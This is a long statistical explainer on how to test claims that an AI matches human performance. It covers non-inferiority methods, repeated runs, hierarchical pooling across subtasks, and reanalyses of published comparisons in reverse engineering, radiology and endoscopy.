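Newcombe's method suits an evaluator who wants to publish a bound, and the Farrington-Manning test suits one who only needs a verdict. Neither guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 5%, as the first row shows. An exact version of the test gives that guarantee by calculating, for every possible human accuracy, the probability that an AI at the margin would produce results at least as favourable as those observed. The highest of these probabilities is the p-value.

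### When the AI and people answer the same items

The formula for paired answers can also give an estimated standard error of zero, even at moderate scores. This happens, for example, when an AI and a person are both right on the same 16 of 20 items and both wrong on the other four, because they never disagree. But even if the AI failed and the person succeeded on 10% of all items, and the reverse never happened, a sample of 20 items would still show no disagreement about 12% of the time.

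*Tango's method* applies the idea behind Farrington-Manning to paired answers. If the AI and the human answer the same 30 items, and each gets one right that the other misses, the usual paired formula gives a lower bound of −7.8 points, so the AI passes. Tango's method instead finds the disagreement rates that best fit the data if the AI is truly 10 points worse. This gives a standard error of 6.5 points, which puts the difference only 1.55 standard errors above the −10-point margin, so the AI fails.

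In Arawjo's simulations of paired right-or-wrong answers, two versions of Tango's method had average coverage of 97% and 98%, and neither fell below 90% in any setting. The bootstrap's coverage was 63% with 15 items and 89% with 100.

Arawjo prefers a simpler method by Bonett and Price, which had similar coverage. The analyst adds two imaginary items, one that only the AI gets right and one that only the human gets right, and then uses the ordinary paired formula. For the 30 items above, this gives a lower bound of −10.3 points, which leads to the same conclusion as Tango's method.

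But this method is too lenient when there is no disagreement. The AI passes after 22 items, compared with 25 under Tango's method and 29 under an exact calculation. An AI exactly at the margin could pass with 22 items nearly 10% of the time. Tango's method is the better default, but an exact test is better when disagreements are very rare.

### What shuffling the labels can test

A permutation test does not rely on a bell curve. The analyst shuffles the labels "AI" and "human" among the answers many times and checks how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed. For right-or-wrong answers from two separate groups, Fisher's exact test calculates the same probability without shuffling.

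Such tests are often stricter than intended, because small samples have few possible outcomes. With five answers from each side, an AI that gets all five right is significantly better only if the humans get at most one right. If both have a true accuracy of 80%, the test wrongly declares the AI better about 0.2% of the time instead of 5%. *Optimal exact tests for multiple binary endpoints* (Ristl, Xi and colleagues, 2016) recovers some of the lost power in small drug trials with several outcomes by choosing which combinations of results count as a success. Its null hypothesis is that the treatments don't differ.

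A permutation test shuffles the AI and human labels, which makes sense only if the labels wouldn't matter under the null hypothesis. In a non-inferiority test they do matter, because the null hypothesis is that the AI is worse by 10 points or more. With continuous scores, such as completion times, the analyst can sometimes adjust the AI's scores by the margin before shuffling. That doesn't work for right-or-wrong answers, because adding 0.1 to a score of 0 or 1 gives a value that no answer could have. For these answers, a permutation test can show that an AI is better than humans, but for a non-zero margin the analyst needs one of the methods above.

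### Repeated runs are not new items

When items are scarce, it is tempting to run the AI on the same ones many times. If N items are each run R times, the variance of the average score is

I/N + W/(N × R),

where I is the variance between items in the AI's chance of success and W is the average variance between runs of the same item. More runs shrink only the second term and leave the noise from the choice of items.

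*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) estimated both parts for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. About 80% of the time, a model solved a problem in all five runs or in none. For the median model, W was about a third of I, so unlimited runs would make the confidence interval only 14% narrower. The largest reduction for any model was 23%. For an AI with 80% accuracy, the median ratio gives the following standard errors.

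| Design | Answers | Standard error for similar items | Standard error for these items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 items, 1 run | 5 | 17.9 points | 9.0 points |
| 5 items, 20 runs | 100 | 15.6 points | 2.0 points |
| 20 items, 5 runs | 100 | 8.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 items, 1 run | 100 | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |

Twenty runs on five items barely improve the estimate of how well the AI would do on other items of the same kind. An analyst who treats the 100 answers as independent would calculate a standard error of 4.0 points. That is about a quarter of the correct standard error for other items of the same kind, and twice the correct one for the five items alone. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with five runs, where the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and twice as wide for the fixed set.

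Repetition would help more if the AI's answers varied more. Zhou and colleagues mostly used a setting that keeps randomness fairly low, and they warn against applying their figures to other settings. They suggest two or three runs per item in a pilot study, which is enough to estimate both variances. If items are expensive, the number of runs that gives the most precision for the money is

√((W/I) × (cost of a new item / cost of a run)).

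On their problems, five runs were best only if a new problem cost roughly 70 to 90 times as much as a run.

*Measuring all the noises* finds that run-to-run noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of items in paired comparisons between language models, where much of the item noise cancels out. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the item noise left in the difference was typically less than half the run-to-run noise. Item noise may cancel less when the comparison is with people, so the finding may not conflict with the point above.

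### Claims about a fixed set of items

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, gives the two targets separate names. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well an AI does on the items in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of similar items. NIST compared 22 models and found that two models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

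The lower bound on an AI's accuracy can depend greatly on whether the claim covers only the tested items or also other items of the same kind. Suppose an AI solves all five items in all 20 runs. The 100 successes give a 95% lower bound of 0.05^(1/100), or 97.0%, on its average accuracy on those five items. For other items of the same kind, the lower bound is only 0.05^(1/5), or 54.9%, because the evaluator has tested only five of them.

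A claim about the fixed items is enough when only those items matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives as examples a driving theory test with published questions and a list of important unsolved problems. A firm that wants an AI to produce the same five reports every week is in a similar position, if their input data don't change much.

An evaluator who treats the items as fixed gives up any claim about the ability they were meant to represent. Someone who has tested five arithmetic problems can say that the AI is reliable on those problems, but not that it matches humans at arithmetic. The claim is also easier to game, since a developer can train the AI on the exact items. Treating the items as fixed also doesn't reduce the noise from sampling people.

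## Can results on other subtasks make up for few items?

An evaluator with only 60 answers on one subtask may have 600 on the whole test. *Partial pooling* estimates performance on each subtask partly from its own data and partly from data on the other subtasks. This makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can't make up for having few items when the claim is about every subtask. Pooling relies on the subtasks being alike, and the claim is false if the AI is worse than humans on even one.

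### How partial pooling works

Let δ be the true difference, AI minus human, on one subtask, and d the observed difference, with standard error s. The usual model has two layers:

d ~ Normal(δ, s²)

δ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The first line describes sampling noise. The second treats the true differences on all the subtasks as draws from one bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the *spread*. It serves as the *prior*, which is what the analyst believes about δ before seeing the subtask's own data. Multiplying the two curves gives the *posterior*, the analyst's beliefs afterwards, which is proportional to

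exp(−½ [(d − δ)²/s² + (δ − μ)²/τ²]).

This is another bell curve. Its peak lies where (d − δ)/s² = (δ − μ)/τ², and solving for δ gives the pooled estimate:

w × d + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

The weight w is the share of the estimate that comes from the subtask's own data, and the posterior standard deviation is s × √w. w moves towards 1 as more items reduce s, and towards 0 as the spread across subtasks shrinks.

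Suppose an AI scores 60% on a subtask where humans score 80%, with about 62 answers from each. The observed difference is −20 points, with a standard error of 8. On its own, this result is inconclusive under a 10-point margin because the 90% interval, −33.2 to −6.8, includes −10. With a *flat prior*, which treats all true differences as equally likely, there is about an 11% probability that the true shortfall is under 10 points.

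Now suppose the differences on the other subtasks average zero and the true differences have a standard deviation of 5 points. The subtask's own result gets a weight of 25/(25 + 64), or 28%, so the estimate shrinks from −20 to −5.6 points. The posterior standard deviation is 4.2 points, and the probability that the shortfall is under 10 points rises to about 85%.

That figure holds only if the average of zero is exact. If the average comes from nine other subtasks that are just as noisy, its standard error is about 3 points. Allowing for this lowers the probability to 73%.

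### The case for pooling

Extreme results in small samples are often noise. With standard errors of 8 points, the lowest of ten observed differences between AI and human scores averages −12.3 points even if the AI is exactly as good as humans on every subtask. If the true differences have a standard deviation of 5 points across subtasks, pooling results from all the subtasks cuts the typical error of each estimate from 8 points to 4.2.

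In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) tested this on real results. They repeatedly drew small samples from large sets of multiple-choice questions, estimated four language models' accuracy on each topic, and compared the estimates with the accuracy on the full sets. They used weights of the same form as w, but pooled towards a prediction based on the topic and the model instead of a plain average. The average squared error was about 30% lower than with separate estimates. But each dataset had at least 40 topics or tasks, which gives a much better estimate of the spread than ten subtasks can.

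Pooling also suits questions about the subtasks as a group. *DEPART* (2026) uses a hierarchical model to estimate how much of the variation in language models' scores is due to the language of the test, with many combinations of language and benchmark observed only once. FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), covers borrowing information between groups of patients within a trial. Healthcare Economist (2026) explains that pooling towards the overall effect can stabilise estimates for small groups, such as the patients in one region.

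### What pooling does to a real weakness

A single exception makes the claim about every subtask false, and pooling estimates exceptions worst. Suppose an analyst uses an average shortfall of zero across subtasks, a spread of 5 points and a standard error of 8 points for each subtask's own estimate. The analyst passes a subtask if the pooled probability that its shortfall is under 10 points is at least 95%. The table compares this rule with the ordinary non-inferiority test.

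| True difference | Passes the separate test | Passes the pooled rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 35% | 91% |
| −5 points | 15% | 76% |
| −10 points | 5% | 54% |
| −15 points | 1% | 30% |
| −20 points | 0.2% | 12% |

Pooling helps a good AI a great deal, but an AI exactly at the margin on a subtask now passes it more than half the time. A Bayesian can reply that such subtasks are rare. If the true differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, only 2.3% of subtasks have a shortfall of 10 points or more, and they will make up less than 5% of the subtasks that pass. That would reassure someone who cares about the long run over many subtasks, but it gives little assurance to a reader who wants to know whether this AI has a serious weakness somewhere.

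Pooled intervals have the same problem. In this example, a pooled 95% interval contains the true difference for 95% of subtasks on average, but less than 1% of the time for a subtask with a true difference of −20 points. Fogliato and colleagues report that most of their intervals covered the truth at least 90% of the time, but these rates are averages over topics, so coverage could still be poor for the weakest topics. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) notes that this kind of shrinkage typically suits problems where the combined error across many estimates matters.

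Other forms of pooling handle exceptions better. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) simulated drug trials in which the treatment had no effect in one group of patients. Separate estimates identified that group 51% of the time. Ridge regression, which pulls large and small differences alike towards the average, much as the bell-curve model does, identified it 20% of the time. The *horseshoe* prior, which pulls small differences strongly towards the average but leaves a few large ones in place, identified it 65% of the time.

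In the running example, if the analyst allows that one subtask in ten comes from a wider bell curve with a spread of 20 points, a subtask with a result of −20 could well be one of these. The probability that its shortfall is under 10 points therefore falls from 85% to 69%.

Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, also found that pooling reduced the average error and made it easier to identify a group that didn't benefit. They recommend routinely showing pooled estimates in charts of trial results. But they address exploratory checks of whether a drug works consistently, not proof that it works in each group. Models that pooled across all kinds of groups at once had somewhat more bias and less reliable intervals.

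All these models assume that the groups are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect any particular group to differ from the others. Wolbers and colleagues suggest leaving a group unpooled if there is a strong reason to expect it to differ. There is often such a reason in AI tests. For example, an analyst who knows that a model has no long-term memory should not pool its score for storing memories with its score for mathematics.

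### How much does the assumed spread matter?

The next table keeps the observed difference of −20 points and changes only the spread.

| Spread | Weight on the subtask's own data | Pooled estimate | Probability of a shortfall under 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6% | −1.2 | over 99.9% |
| 3 points | 12% | −2.5 | 99.6% |
| 4 points | 20% | −4.0 | 95% |
| 5 points | 28% | −5.6 | 85% |
| 8 points | 50% | −10.0 | 50% |
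| 10 points | 61% | −12.2 | 36% |
| 20 points | 86% | −17.2 | 16% |
| No pooling | 100% | −20.0 | 11% |

With a spread of 4 points or less, the subtask passes at the 95% level even though the observed shortfall is twice the margin. Results from ten subtasks this noisy can't determine the true spread. If it is 5 points and each standard error is 8, the standard estimate of the spread is zero about 31% of the time, and the analyst would then ignore the subtask's own result altogether.

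The assumed spread can also nearly determine the overall conclusion before the analyst looks at any subtask separately. If the average difference is known to be zero and the spread is 5 points, the probability that all ten true shortfalls are under 10 points is already 79%. With a spread of 3 points, it is 99.6%.

Researchers already use such models to evaluate AI. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute. It fits hierarchical models in which answers belong to subdomains, subdomains to domains and domains to AI models, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark also lowers the estimate for another. They say it gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, which matters because running an AI agent on a single task can cost hundreds of dollars.

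Stable estimates can still be wrong about an unusual subtask. In their question-answering examples, Luettgau and colleagues measure the spread between subtasks in log-odds and use a prior that makes values above 0.2 unlikely. For accuracies near 80%, 0.2 is about 3 percentage points. They describe their priors as mildly informative, and thousands of answers easily outweighed them in the case of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. But with 20 answers on a subtask and a spread of 0.1, the subtask's own data would get a weight of only about 3% in the estimate.

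Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, compared HiBayES with unpooled estimates on simulated data. The data covered four subtasks with 100 to 1,000 items each, and the true overall success rate was 58.6%. When the subtask weights were known, HiBayES was off by 1.1 points and unpooled estimates with flat priors were off by 0.8. With about ten times as many items, the two methods gave almost identical answers. They conclude that pooling can add bias when data are scarce. The evidence for this is weak, since the 90% intervals were more than 5 points wide and they compared only the overall rate.

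Their own method is more useful here. It replaces the single prior with a range of plausible ones and reports the resulting range of answers. For the weak subtask, spreads from 3 to 10 points give probabilities from 99.6% down to 36%, so the pooled data don't support a firm conclusion.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a study of whether AI helps beginners with five laboratory tasks, fitted both pooled and separate models and chose a pooled one by testing how well each predicted results left out of the fit. This is a sensible way to find the model with the best predictions overall, but it can't show that pooling is safe for the worst task. A model can have the best predictions overall because it predicts four tasks better, even if it predicts the fifth worse.

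### How likely is it that every subtask passes?

A Bayesian rule for the overall claim could require a 95% posterior probability that the AI matches humans on all ten subtasks. A 95% probability on each subtask isn't enough. If the ten are independent, the joint probability is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Luettgau and colleagues say that their models need no correction for multiple comparisons, but an analyst using this rule must still calculate the joint probability. The usual way is to draw many sets of ten true differences from the posterior and count how often all ten lie above −10 points.

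The intersection-union test would pass the same AI. With a flat prior, the posterior probability of a match is approximately one minus the p-value, so ten p-values of exactly 5% correspond to ten probabilities of about 95%. The verdicts differ because the test limits how often an AI with at least one failing subtask would pass, whereas the joint posterior estimates the probability that this AI has a failing subtask, given its results.

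To reach a joint probability of 95%, an AI needs a probability of about 99.5% on each of ten equal subtasks. If the AI and the humans both score 80%, that takes about 211 answers from each side per subtask, compared with 87 for the separate tests. The gap is smaller when only one or two subtasks are close to the margin. In the earlier example where the AI narrowly passed all ten separate tests with 400 answers per score, its joint probability with flat priors is 93%.

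Even flat priors count heavily against the joint claim. If all true differences are equally likely over a very wide range, each has about an even chance of being above −10 points, and the prior probability that all ten are is about one in 1,000. Under the bell curve with a spread of 5 points, it was 79%. The joint posterior can therefore depend heavily on the choice of prior, which readers may dispute, while the false claim rate of the separate tests doesn't depend on a prior.

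Luettgau and colleagues suggest a Bayesian shortcut that is worse than either approach. Under their rule, two AI models perform equivalently if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies inside the wider one. The rule has no margin, and small samples make it easier to satisfy. If an AI gets three of five items right, its interval runs from roughly 22% to 88%. Humans who get 400 of 500 right have an interval from about 76% to 83%. This lies inside the AI's interval, so the two would count as equivalent even though the AI scored 20 percentage points lower.

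### Equivalence as a decision with costs

Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, argues that approving a generic drug is a decision, so the regulator should weigh the consequences of being wrong. He was replying to Berger and Hsu (1996), who assessed equivalence with tests and confidence intervals. He objects that a significance test focuses on the risk of approving a bad drug, without weighing it against the harm of rejecting a good one or accounting for how bad the drug is.

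Lindley's procedure needs a *loss function*, which gives the cost of declaring equivalence, compared with denying it, for each possible true difference θ. His example is

L(θ) = A − (A + B) × exp(−θ²/(2c²)).

Declaring equivalence gives a loss L(θ) of −B if the drugs are identical and A if they are very different. The constant c makes the loss zero at the margin. The regulator averages L(θ) over the posterior and declares equivalence if the average is negative.

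Lindley sets A at 0.95 and B at 0.05, which makes approving a very different drug 19 times as bad as rejecting an identical one. With a margin of 10 points and a standard error of 2, his rule accepts observed differences of up to 9.8 points in either direction, while TOST accepts only those up to about 6.7. With a standard error of 8, his rule still accepts differences of up to 6.4 points, while TOST accepts none.

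The difference comes from the loss near the margin. TOST behaves as if the loss jumped from −B to A at the margin. If P is the probability of equivalence, the average loss is then A × (1 − P) − B × P. Since A and B add up to 1, this is negative only when P exceeds A, which is 95%. Under such a loss, a true difference of 10.1 points is as bad as one of 50, and one of 9.9 is as good as none. Lindley finds this unrealistic, but he also thinks his own curve may rise too slowly and would prefer something in between.

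For an organisation deciding whether to use an AI, weighing the harm of a false claim against the harm of a missed match is better than using a fixed 5% rule. With a loss that jumps at the margin, a subtask needs a probability of 95% to pass if a false claim is 19 times as bad as a missed match, but only 80% if it is four times as bad. The weak subtask, with a pooled probability of 85%, therefore fails in the first case and passes in the second.

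Lindley wants the drug company and the regulator to agree on a loss function and publish it. Agreement is harder for a public claim that an AI matches humans, because readers have different loss functions and the developer gains from a favourable choice. Berger and Hsu's approach requires only a margin and an error rate, and it limits false claims whatever the reader believes or stands to lose. Separate tests are therefore the better basis for a public claim. A buyer can still combine the published results with their own loss function.

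### Does finding no variation justify pooling?

An analyst might first check whether the AI's difference from humans varies between subtasks, and pool the results if they find no variation. In 1985, Gail and Simon published a test, now well known in medical research, for the most serious kind of variation, in which a treatment helps some groups and harms others. They called this pattern *crossover* interaction. If only the size of the effect varies, not its direction, the interaction is *non-crossover*.

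The null hypothesis is that the AI is at least as good as humans on every subtask, or no better on every subtask. The test takes three steps:

1. Divide each observed difference by its standard error and square the result.
2. Add up the squares for the subtasks where the AI is ahead, and separately for those where it is behind.
3. Conclude that the direction changes only if both sums exceed a critical value, which is about 11.0 for ten subtasks and a 5% error rate.

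The weak subtask contributes (20/8)², or 6.25. If the AI is behind only on that subtask, the test finds no crossover, even though the shortfall is twice the margin. With a standard error of 8, the observed shortfall on a lone weak subtask would have to exceed 26 points for the test to find a crossover. System A from the first section truly leads humans by 10 points on nine subtasks and trails them by 20 on the tenth. With 50 items per subtask, the test would find that crossover only about one time in seven.

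*Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction* (Boos, Brownie and Zhang, 1996) calculates how weak the Gail-Simon test is in trials of ordinary size. Its example is a trial with ten equal groups and 80% power to detect the average effect. If the treatment harms one group as much as it helps on average, the test has at most a 22% chance of detecting the crossover. With two such groups, the chance is at most 35%. Boos, Brownie and Zhang warn that researchers may see clear signs of variation, get a nonsignificant result from the test and wrongly conclude that the variation doesn't matter.

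Different tests can give different impressions of the same data. Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles (2014), in *Detecting Qualitative Interaction*, reanalysed a trial of cooling patients during brain surgery. Among men, 69% of cooled patients recovered well, compared with 57% of the others. Among women, the figures were 64% and 66%. The Gail-Simon test found no significant crossover, meaning benefit to one sex and harm to the other (p > 0.2), but a hierarchical Bayesian model raised the probability of crossover from 16% to 64%. The probability that cooling helped one sex by at least 10 points and harmed the other by at least 10 was practically zero, so most of the evidence for crossover concerned a harm too small to matter.

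Another problem with using the test for capability claims is that it checks only for a change of sign and does not account for the margin. An AI that is 15 points worse than humans on all ten subtasks fails every one, but it has no crossover. An AI that is 2 points ahead on five subtasks and 2 points behind on the other five has crossover, even though it matches humans on all ten. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, the manual for a statistics program, also describes one-sided versions, such as a test of the null hypothesis that all the differences are positive. These come closer to the question, but their null hypothesis is still the wrong way round.

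The ordinary test for any variation among subtasks is not much safer. If an AI equals humans on nine subtasks and trails them by 20 points on the tenth, with standard errors of 8 points, the test misses the variation about 70% of the time. An analyst who pooled the subtasks after a nonsignificant result would repeat the mistake of treating "no significant difference" as a match.

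## What do published claims of matching humans show when tested this way?

Reverse engineers work out what a program does without its source code, often because they suspect it is malware. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this as well as skilled people. They ran a separate non-inferiority test for each task, with a stated margin.

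The two tasks were to analyse programs called RPC and Secrets, which 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. RPC hides a secret file behind a custom communication protocol, and Secrets is an encrypted file manager with exploitable weaknesses. A write-up earned one point for each key fact the analyst discovered, up to seven per program. Nine models made five attempts at each program and, like the people in the earlier study, could not run it.

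The human reference was the average score of the ten highest-ranked people on each program, 6.7 points on RPC and 5.5 on Secrets. The margin was one point, which Doria and colleagues justify by noting that even strong analysts sometimes miss one of the seven facts. The earlier warning about margins based on human variation applies, but this margin isn't very generous. The 28 people ranked in the middle scored 4.2 and 3.3, so an AI no better than a typical participant would fail the test.

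### Three models pass, but their group doesn't

Doria and colleagues tested the models individually and in groups. The "frontier" group consisted of GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table also includes Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. The published means and standard deviations are enough to calculate the lower bounds for single models.

| | RPC score | Lower bound | Secrets score | Lower bound | Passes both? |
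|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | −0.36 | 6.0 | +0.09 | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | −0.64 | 6.0 | −0.22 | yes |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | −0.64 | 6.2 | −0.13 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | −6.57 | 3.2 | −3.13 | no |
| Frontier group | 5.2 | −2.21 | 5.07 | −0.92 | no |

The group trails the top humans by 1.50 points on RPC and 0.43 on Secrets, so it fails the test on RPC and passes on Secrets. The RPC failure counts as inconclusive in the four-verdict scheme because the 90% interval, from −2.21 to about −0.79, includes the margin.

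The pass on Secrets is more misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro trails the humans by 2.3 points there, but the other two models raise the average enough to pass. An average over models can hide a weak model, just as an average over subtasks can hide a weak subtask. Results for single models are more useful because people use individual models.

Six of the nine models failed, which is some evidence of assay sensitivity, the test's ability to detect a model that is worse than humans. But they failed by wide margins, so their results don't show whether the test could detect a shortfall of one or two points.

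### Five identical scores

GPT-5.5 Pro scored six points on all five attempts at Secrets, so its estimated standard deviation is zero. The standard error then includes only the noise in the human scores, and the lower bound rises above zero, which, taken literally, would mean the model is better than the top humans.

That conclusion is too strong. A model that scored something other than six on 45% of its attempts would still get five sixes in a row about 5% of the time. If the tested model's scores on Secrets varied as much as its scores on RPC, the lower bound would be −0.03 instead of +0.09. It would still pass the non-inferiority test easily, so assuming zero variation on Secrets affects only the claim that the model is better.

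### Eighteen tests and a correction

Nine models and two programs make 18 tests. Doria and colleagues adjusted for the number of tests with the *Benjamini-Hochberg* procedure, which limits the expected share of false successes among the accepted results, whereas Holm's method limits the chance of any false success. The analyst sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 5% × k/18, and accepts the results with the k smallest p-values. Here the procedure accepts six results, the same six that would have passed without a correction.

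Claiming that one chosen model matches the humans on both programs requires no correction for multiple testing, because the model has to pass both tests. But a list of all the models that match the humans needs a correction, because any of the nine could be included by luck.

However, it would be better to take the larger of each model's two p-values and correct those nine values than to correct all 18. Each claim about a model depends on two results, so if one of the six accepted results were false, only a sixth of the results would be wrong, but a third of the three claims about models would be.

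The three smallest p-values are about 0.001 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 0.008 for both Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. With the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, all three models stay on the list. With Holm's method, the second-smallest p-value must be at most 5%/8, or 0.00625, so only GPT-5.5 Pro stays. The results for the other two are therefore less certain for readers who want a list without any errors.

### Which humans, and which programs?

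Doria and colleagues ranked the analysts separately for each of the two programs, by score divided by time taken, and then compared the models with each top ten on score alone. The two top tens may be different people, so a model that passes both tests meets a combined standard that perhaps no single analyst meets.

Because people were chosen by their results, some of the ten were probably lucky, and their average on another program of the same kind would be lower. This makes the standard somewhat harder to meet, which reduces the risk of falsely claiming to match humans. Ranking by speed could make the standard easier to meet by excluding slow but thorough analysts. There were probably few of these, since the middle group's scores on Secrets averaged 3.3 with a standard deviation of only 0.8.

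A more serious limitation is that each program is a single item, so five attempts at the same program show how consistent a model is, but not how it would do on another program. Of the 48 participants, 39 agreed that the two tasks were representative of real software, which is encouraging but doesn't replace a larger sample of programs.

Results from two programs give little information about programs in general. If the programs are a random sample, the analyst has only two differences per model and must use a cut-off of 6.314 standard errors, from the t distribution with one degree of freedom. Claude Opus 4.8 leads the top humans by 0.2 points on average, with a lower bound of −1.7, and Kimi K3 leads by 0.3, with a lower bound of −2.2. Only GPT-5.5 Pro stays within the margin, with a lower bound of −0.96. It does so only because its two differences happen to be similar.

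Both programs were also public before some of the models finished training. Doria and colleagues say they can't rule out that a model had seen the source code, although the scoring rubrics and reference answers were never published.

Results also depended on how the model received the code. Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, scored 3.2 on RPC when it had to retrieve the code piece by piece with tools. When it received a complete reconstruction of the code at the start, it scored 6.8 or 7.0, depending on the reconstruction software, and both scores were non-inferior to those of the top humans. It did not show non-inferiority on Secrets. A model may therefore fail a test because it has trouble using the tools rather than analysing the code.

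The results support a narrow claim that, on these two programs, three models were less than one point worse than the average of the ten highest-ranked people, about the top fifth of the 48. The models took about 11 minutes per program, while the top humans took 47 to 75 minutes.

### Radiology without a margin

Radiologists and AI developers have compared results condition by condition for years, usually without setting a margin. In an early example from 2018, Rajpurkar and colleagues tested CheXNeXt, a Stanford program, alongside nine radiologists on 420 chest X-rays and 14 conditions. They called its performance radiologist-level on 11 of the 14. The program was significantly better than the radiologists on one of those 11 and not significantly different on the other ten.

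They also applied a Bonferroni correction for the 14 conditions, which under this criterion made it easier for the program to count as radiologist-level.

*An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI* (Arzamasov, Vasilev and colleagues, 2023) is a larger study that makes the same mistake, despite its title. It compared eight commercial AI models with 204 radiologists from 11 countries on three types of image, including fluorography, a form of chest imaging that some countries use for screening. The paper states no margin, and its null hypothesis is that the AI and the radiologists have the same AUC, which measures how well a reader separates diseased from healthy cases.

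| Type of image | Cases analysed | AI's AUC | Radiologists' AUC | p-value for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 90 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.104 |
| Fluorography | 162 | 0.83 | 0.98 | under 0.01 |
| Mammography, general radiologists | 151 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

Arzamasov and colleagues conclude that the AI was non-inferior to radiologists on chest X-rays but inferior on mammograms. But the AI's observed shortfall is 0.05 on both. The lower bounds on the difference, calculated from the p-values, are roughly −0.10 for chest X-rays and −0.08 for mammograms. The evidence that the AI is no worse is therefore slightly stronger for mammograms than for chest X-rays.

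The study of 101 radiologists described earlier used a margin of 0.05. Neither result could pass with that margin, because the observed shortfall already equals it. The AI clearly fails on fluorography, where the top of its 95% interval (0.90) is 0.06 below the bottom of the radiologists' interval (0.96).

The results by experience are weaker still. Cases generally counted only if at least five radiologists had rated them, which left few cases for some groups. In fluorography, radiologists with less than a year of experience had an AUC of 0.96 on 14 cases, while the AI had 0.83 on the full set. Because this difference was not significant (p = 0.25), Arzamasov and colleagues call the AI non-inferior to this group. Radiologists with five to ten years of experience classified all 12 of their cases perfectly, but their difference from the AI was not significant either (p = 0.09). Only the most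 experienced group, with 27 cases, differed significantly from the AI.

The human reference is also harder to match than the average radiologist, which is how Arzamasov and colleagues describe it. They used the median rating of all the people who read each case, which is closer to the judgement of a team. The AI score was an average over two or four models, so it doesn't describe any product a hospital could buy. Their analysis also leaves out the variation between radiologists.

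### A trial that set a margin and missed it

Tani, Ishihara and colleagues (2023), in *A single-center prospective study evaluating the usefulness of artificial intelligence*, tested an AI on patients at high risk of oesophageal cancer. During each examination, an endoscopist classified suspicious areas as cancer or not, and the AI then did the same. The correct answer came from a biopsy or the removed tissue.

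Tani and colleagues set the margin at 10 percentage points, with a one-sided error rate of 5%. They reasoned that an AI within 10 points of specialists at a cancer hospital would be worth recommending to general endoscopists. Passing the test would have shown that the AI was useful to less experienced doctors, not that it matched the specialists.

On 237 lesions, the AI was right 80.6% of the time and the endoscopists 85.7%, a difference of −5.1 points (90% interval −10.7 to +0.6). Tani and colleagues report that they did not prove non-inferiority, because the lower end of the interval is below the margin of −10. The result is inconclusive in the four-verdict scheme.

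Tani and colleagues made the trial large enough for an AI that led endoscopists by 5 points, which they expected because an earlier study had put the AI at 83% and endoscopists at 78%. An AI that is truly 5 points worse would pass a test of this size only about 40% of the time. They think the AI's performance dropped mainly because they had trained it on compressed images, whereas the live examinations produced uncompressed ones.

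The verdict also depends on the formula used for the interval. The AI and the endoscopists judged the same lesions, but the published interval matches the formula for separate samples. The formula for paired samples requires the number of lesions that both got wrong, and the paper gives only the totals for each. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on seven or eight lesions, and the AI would still fail. If both were wrong on 15 or more, the lower bound would be above −10 and the AI would pass.

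Tani and colleagues also report accuracy by lesion size and location. The next table separates cancers from other lesions and adds intervals for the difference, calculated with the same formula as the published interval.

| Lesions | Number | AI | Endoscopists | 90% interval for the difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 mm | 192 | 82.8% | 86.5% | −9.7 to +2.4 | no worse |
| 10 mm or more | 45 | 71.1% | 82.2% | −25.7 to +3.4 | inconclusive |
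| Upper oesophagus | 39 | 82.1% | 84.6% | −16.4 to +11.3 | inconclusive |
| Middle | 102 | 82.4% | 85.3% | −11.4 to +5.5 | inconclusive |
| Lower | 96 | 78.1% | 86.5% | −17.3 to +0.7 | inconclusive |
| Cancers | 44 | 68.2% | 61.4% | −9.9 to +23.5 | no worse |
| Not cancer | 193 | 83.4% | 91.2% | −13.3 to −2.2 | inconclusive |

None of the three ways of dividing the lesions supports the claim that the AI is no worse than the endoscopists in every group. In the upper and middle oesophagus, the AI was within 3 points of the endoscopists, but the samples are too small to rule out that it is 10 points worse.

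The last two rows show that the AI found 30 of the 44 cancers and the endoscopists found 27, but the AI raised 32 false alarms to their 17. Overall accuracy weights these results by how common cancer is in the sample. Only 19% of the lesions were cancers, compared with 39% to 57% in earlier validation studies. If half had been cancers, the same error rates would have given the AI an accuracy of 75.8% and the endoscopists 76.3%. Judging each kind of lesion separately avoids this dependence on the mix.

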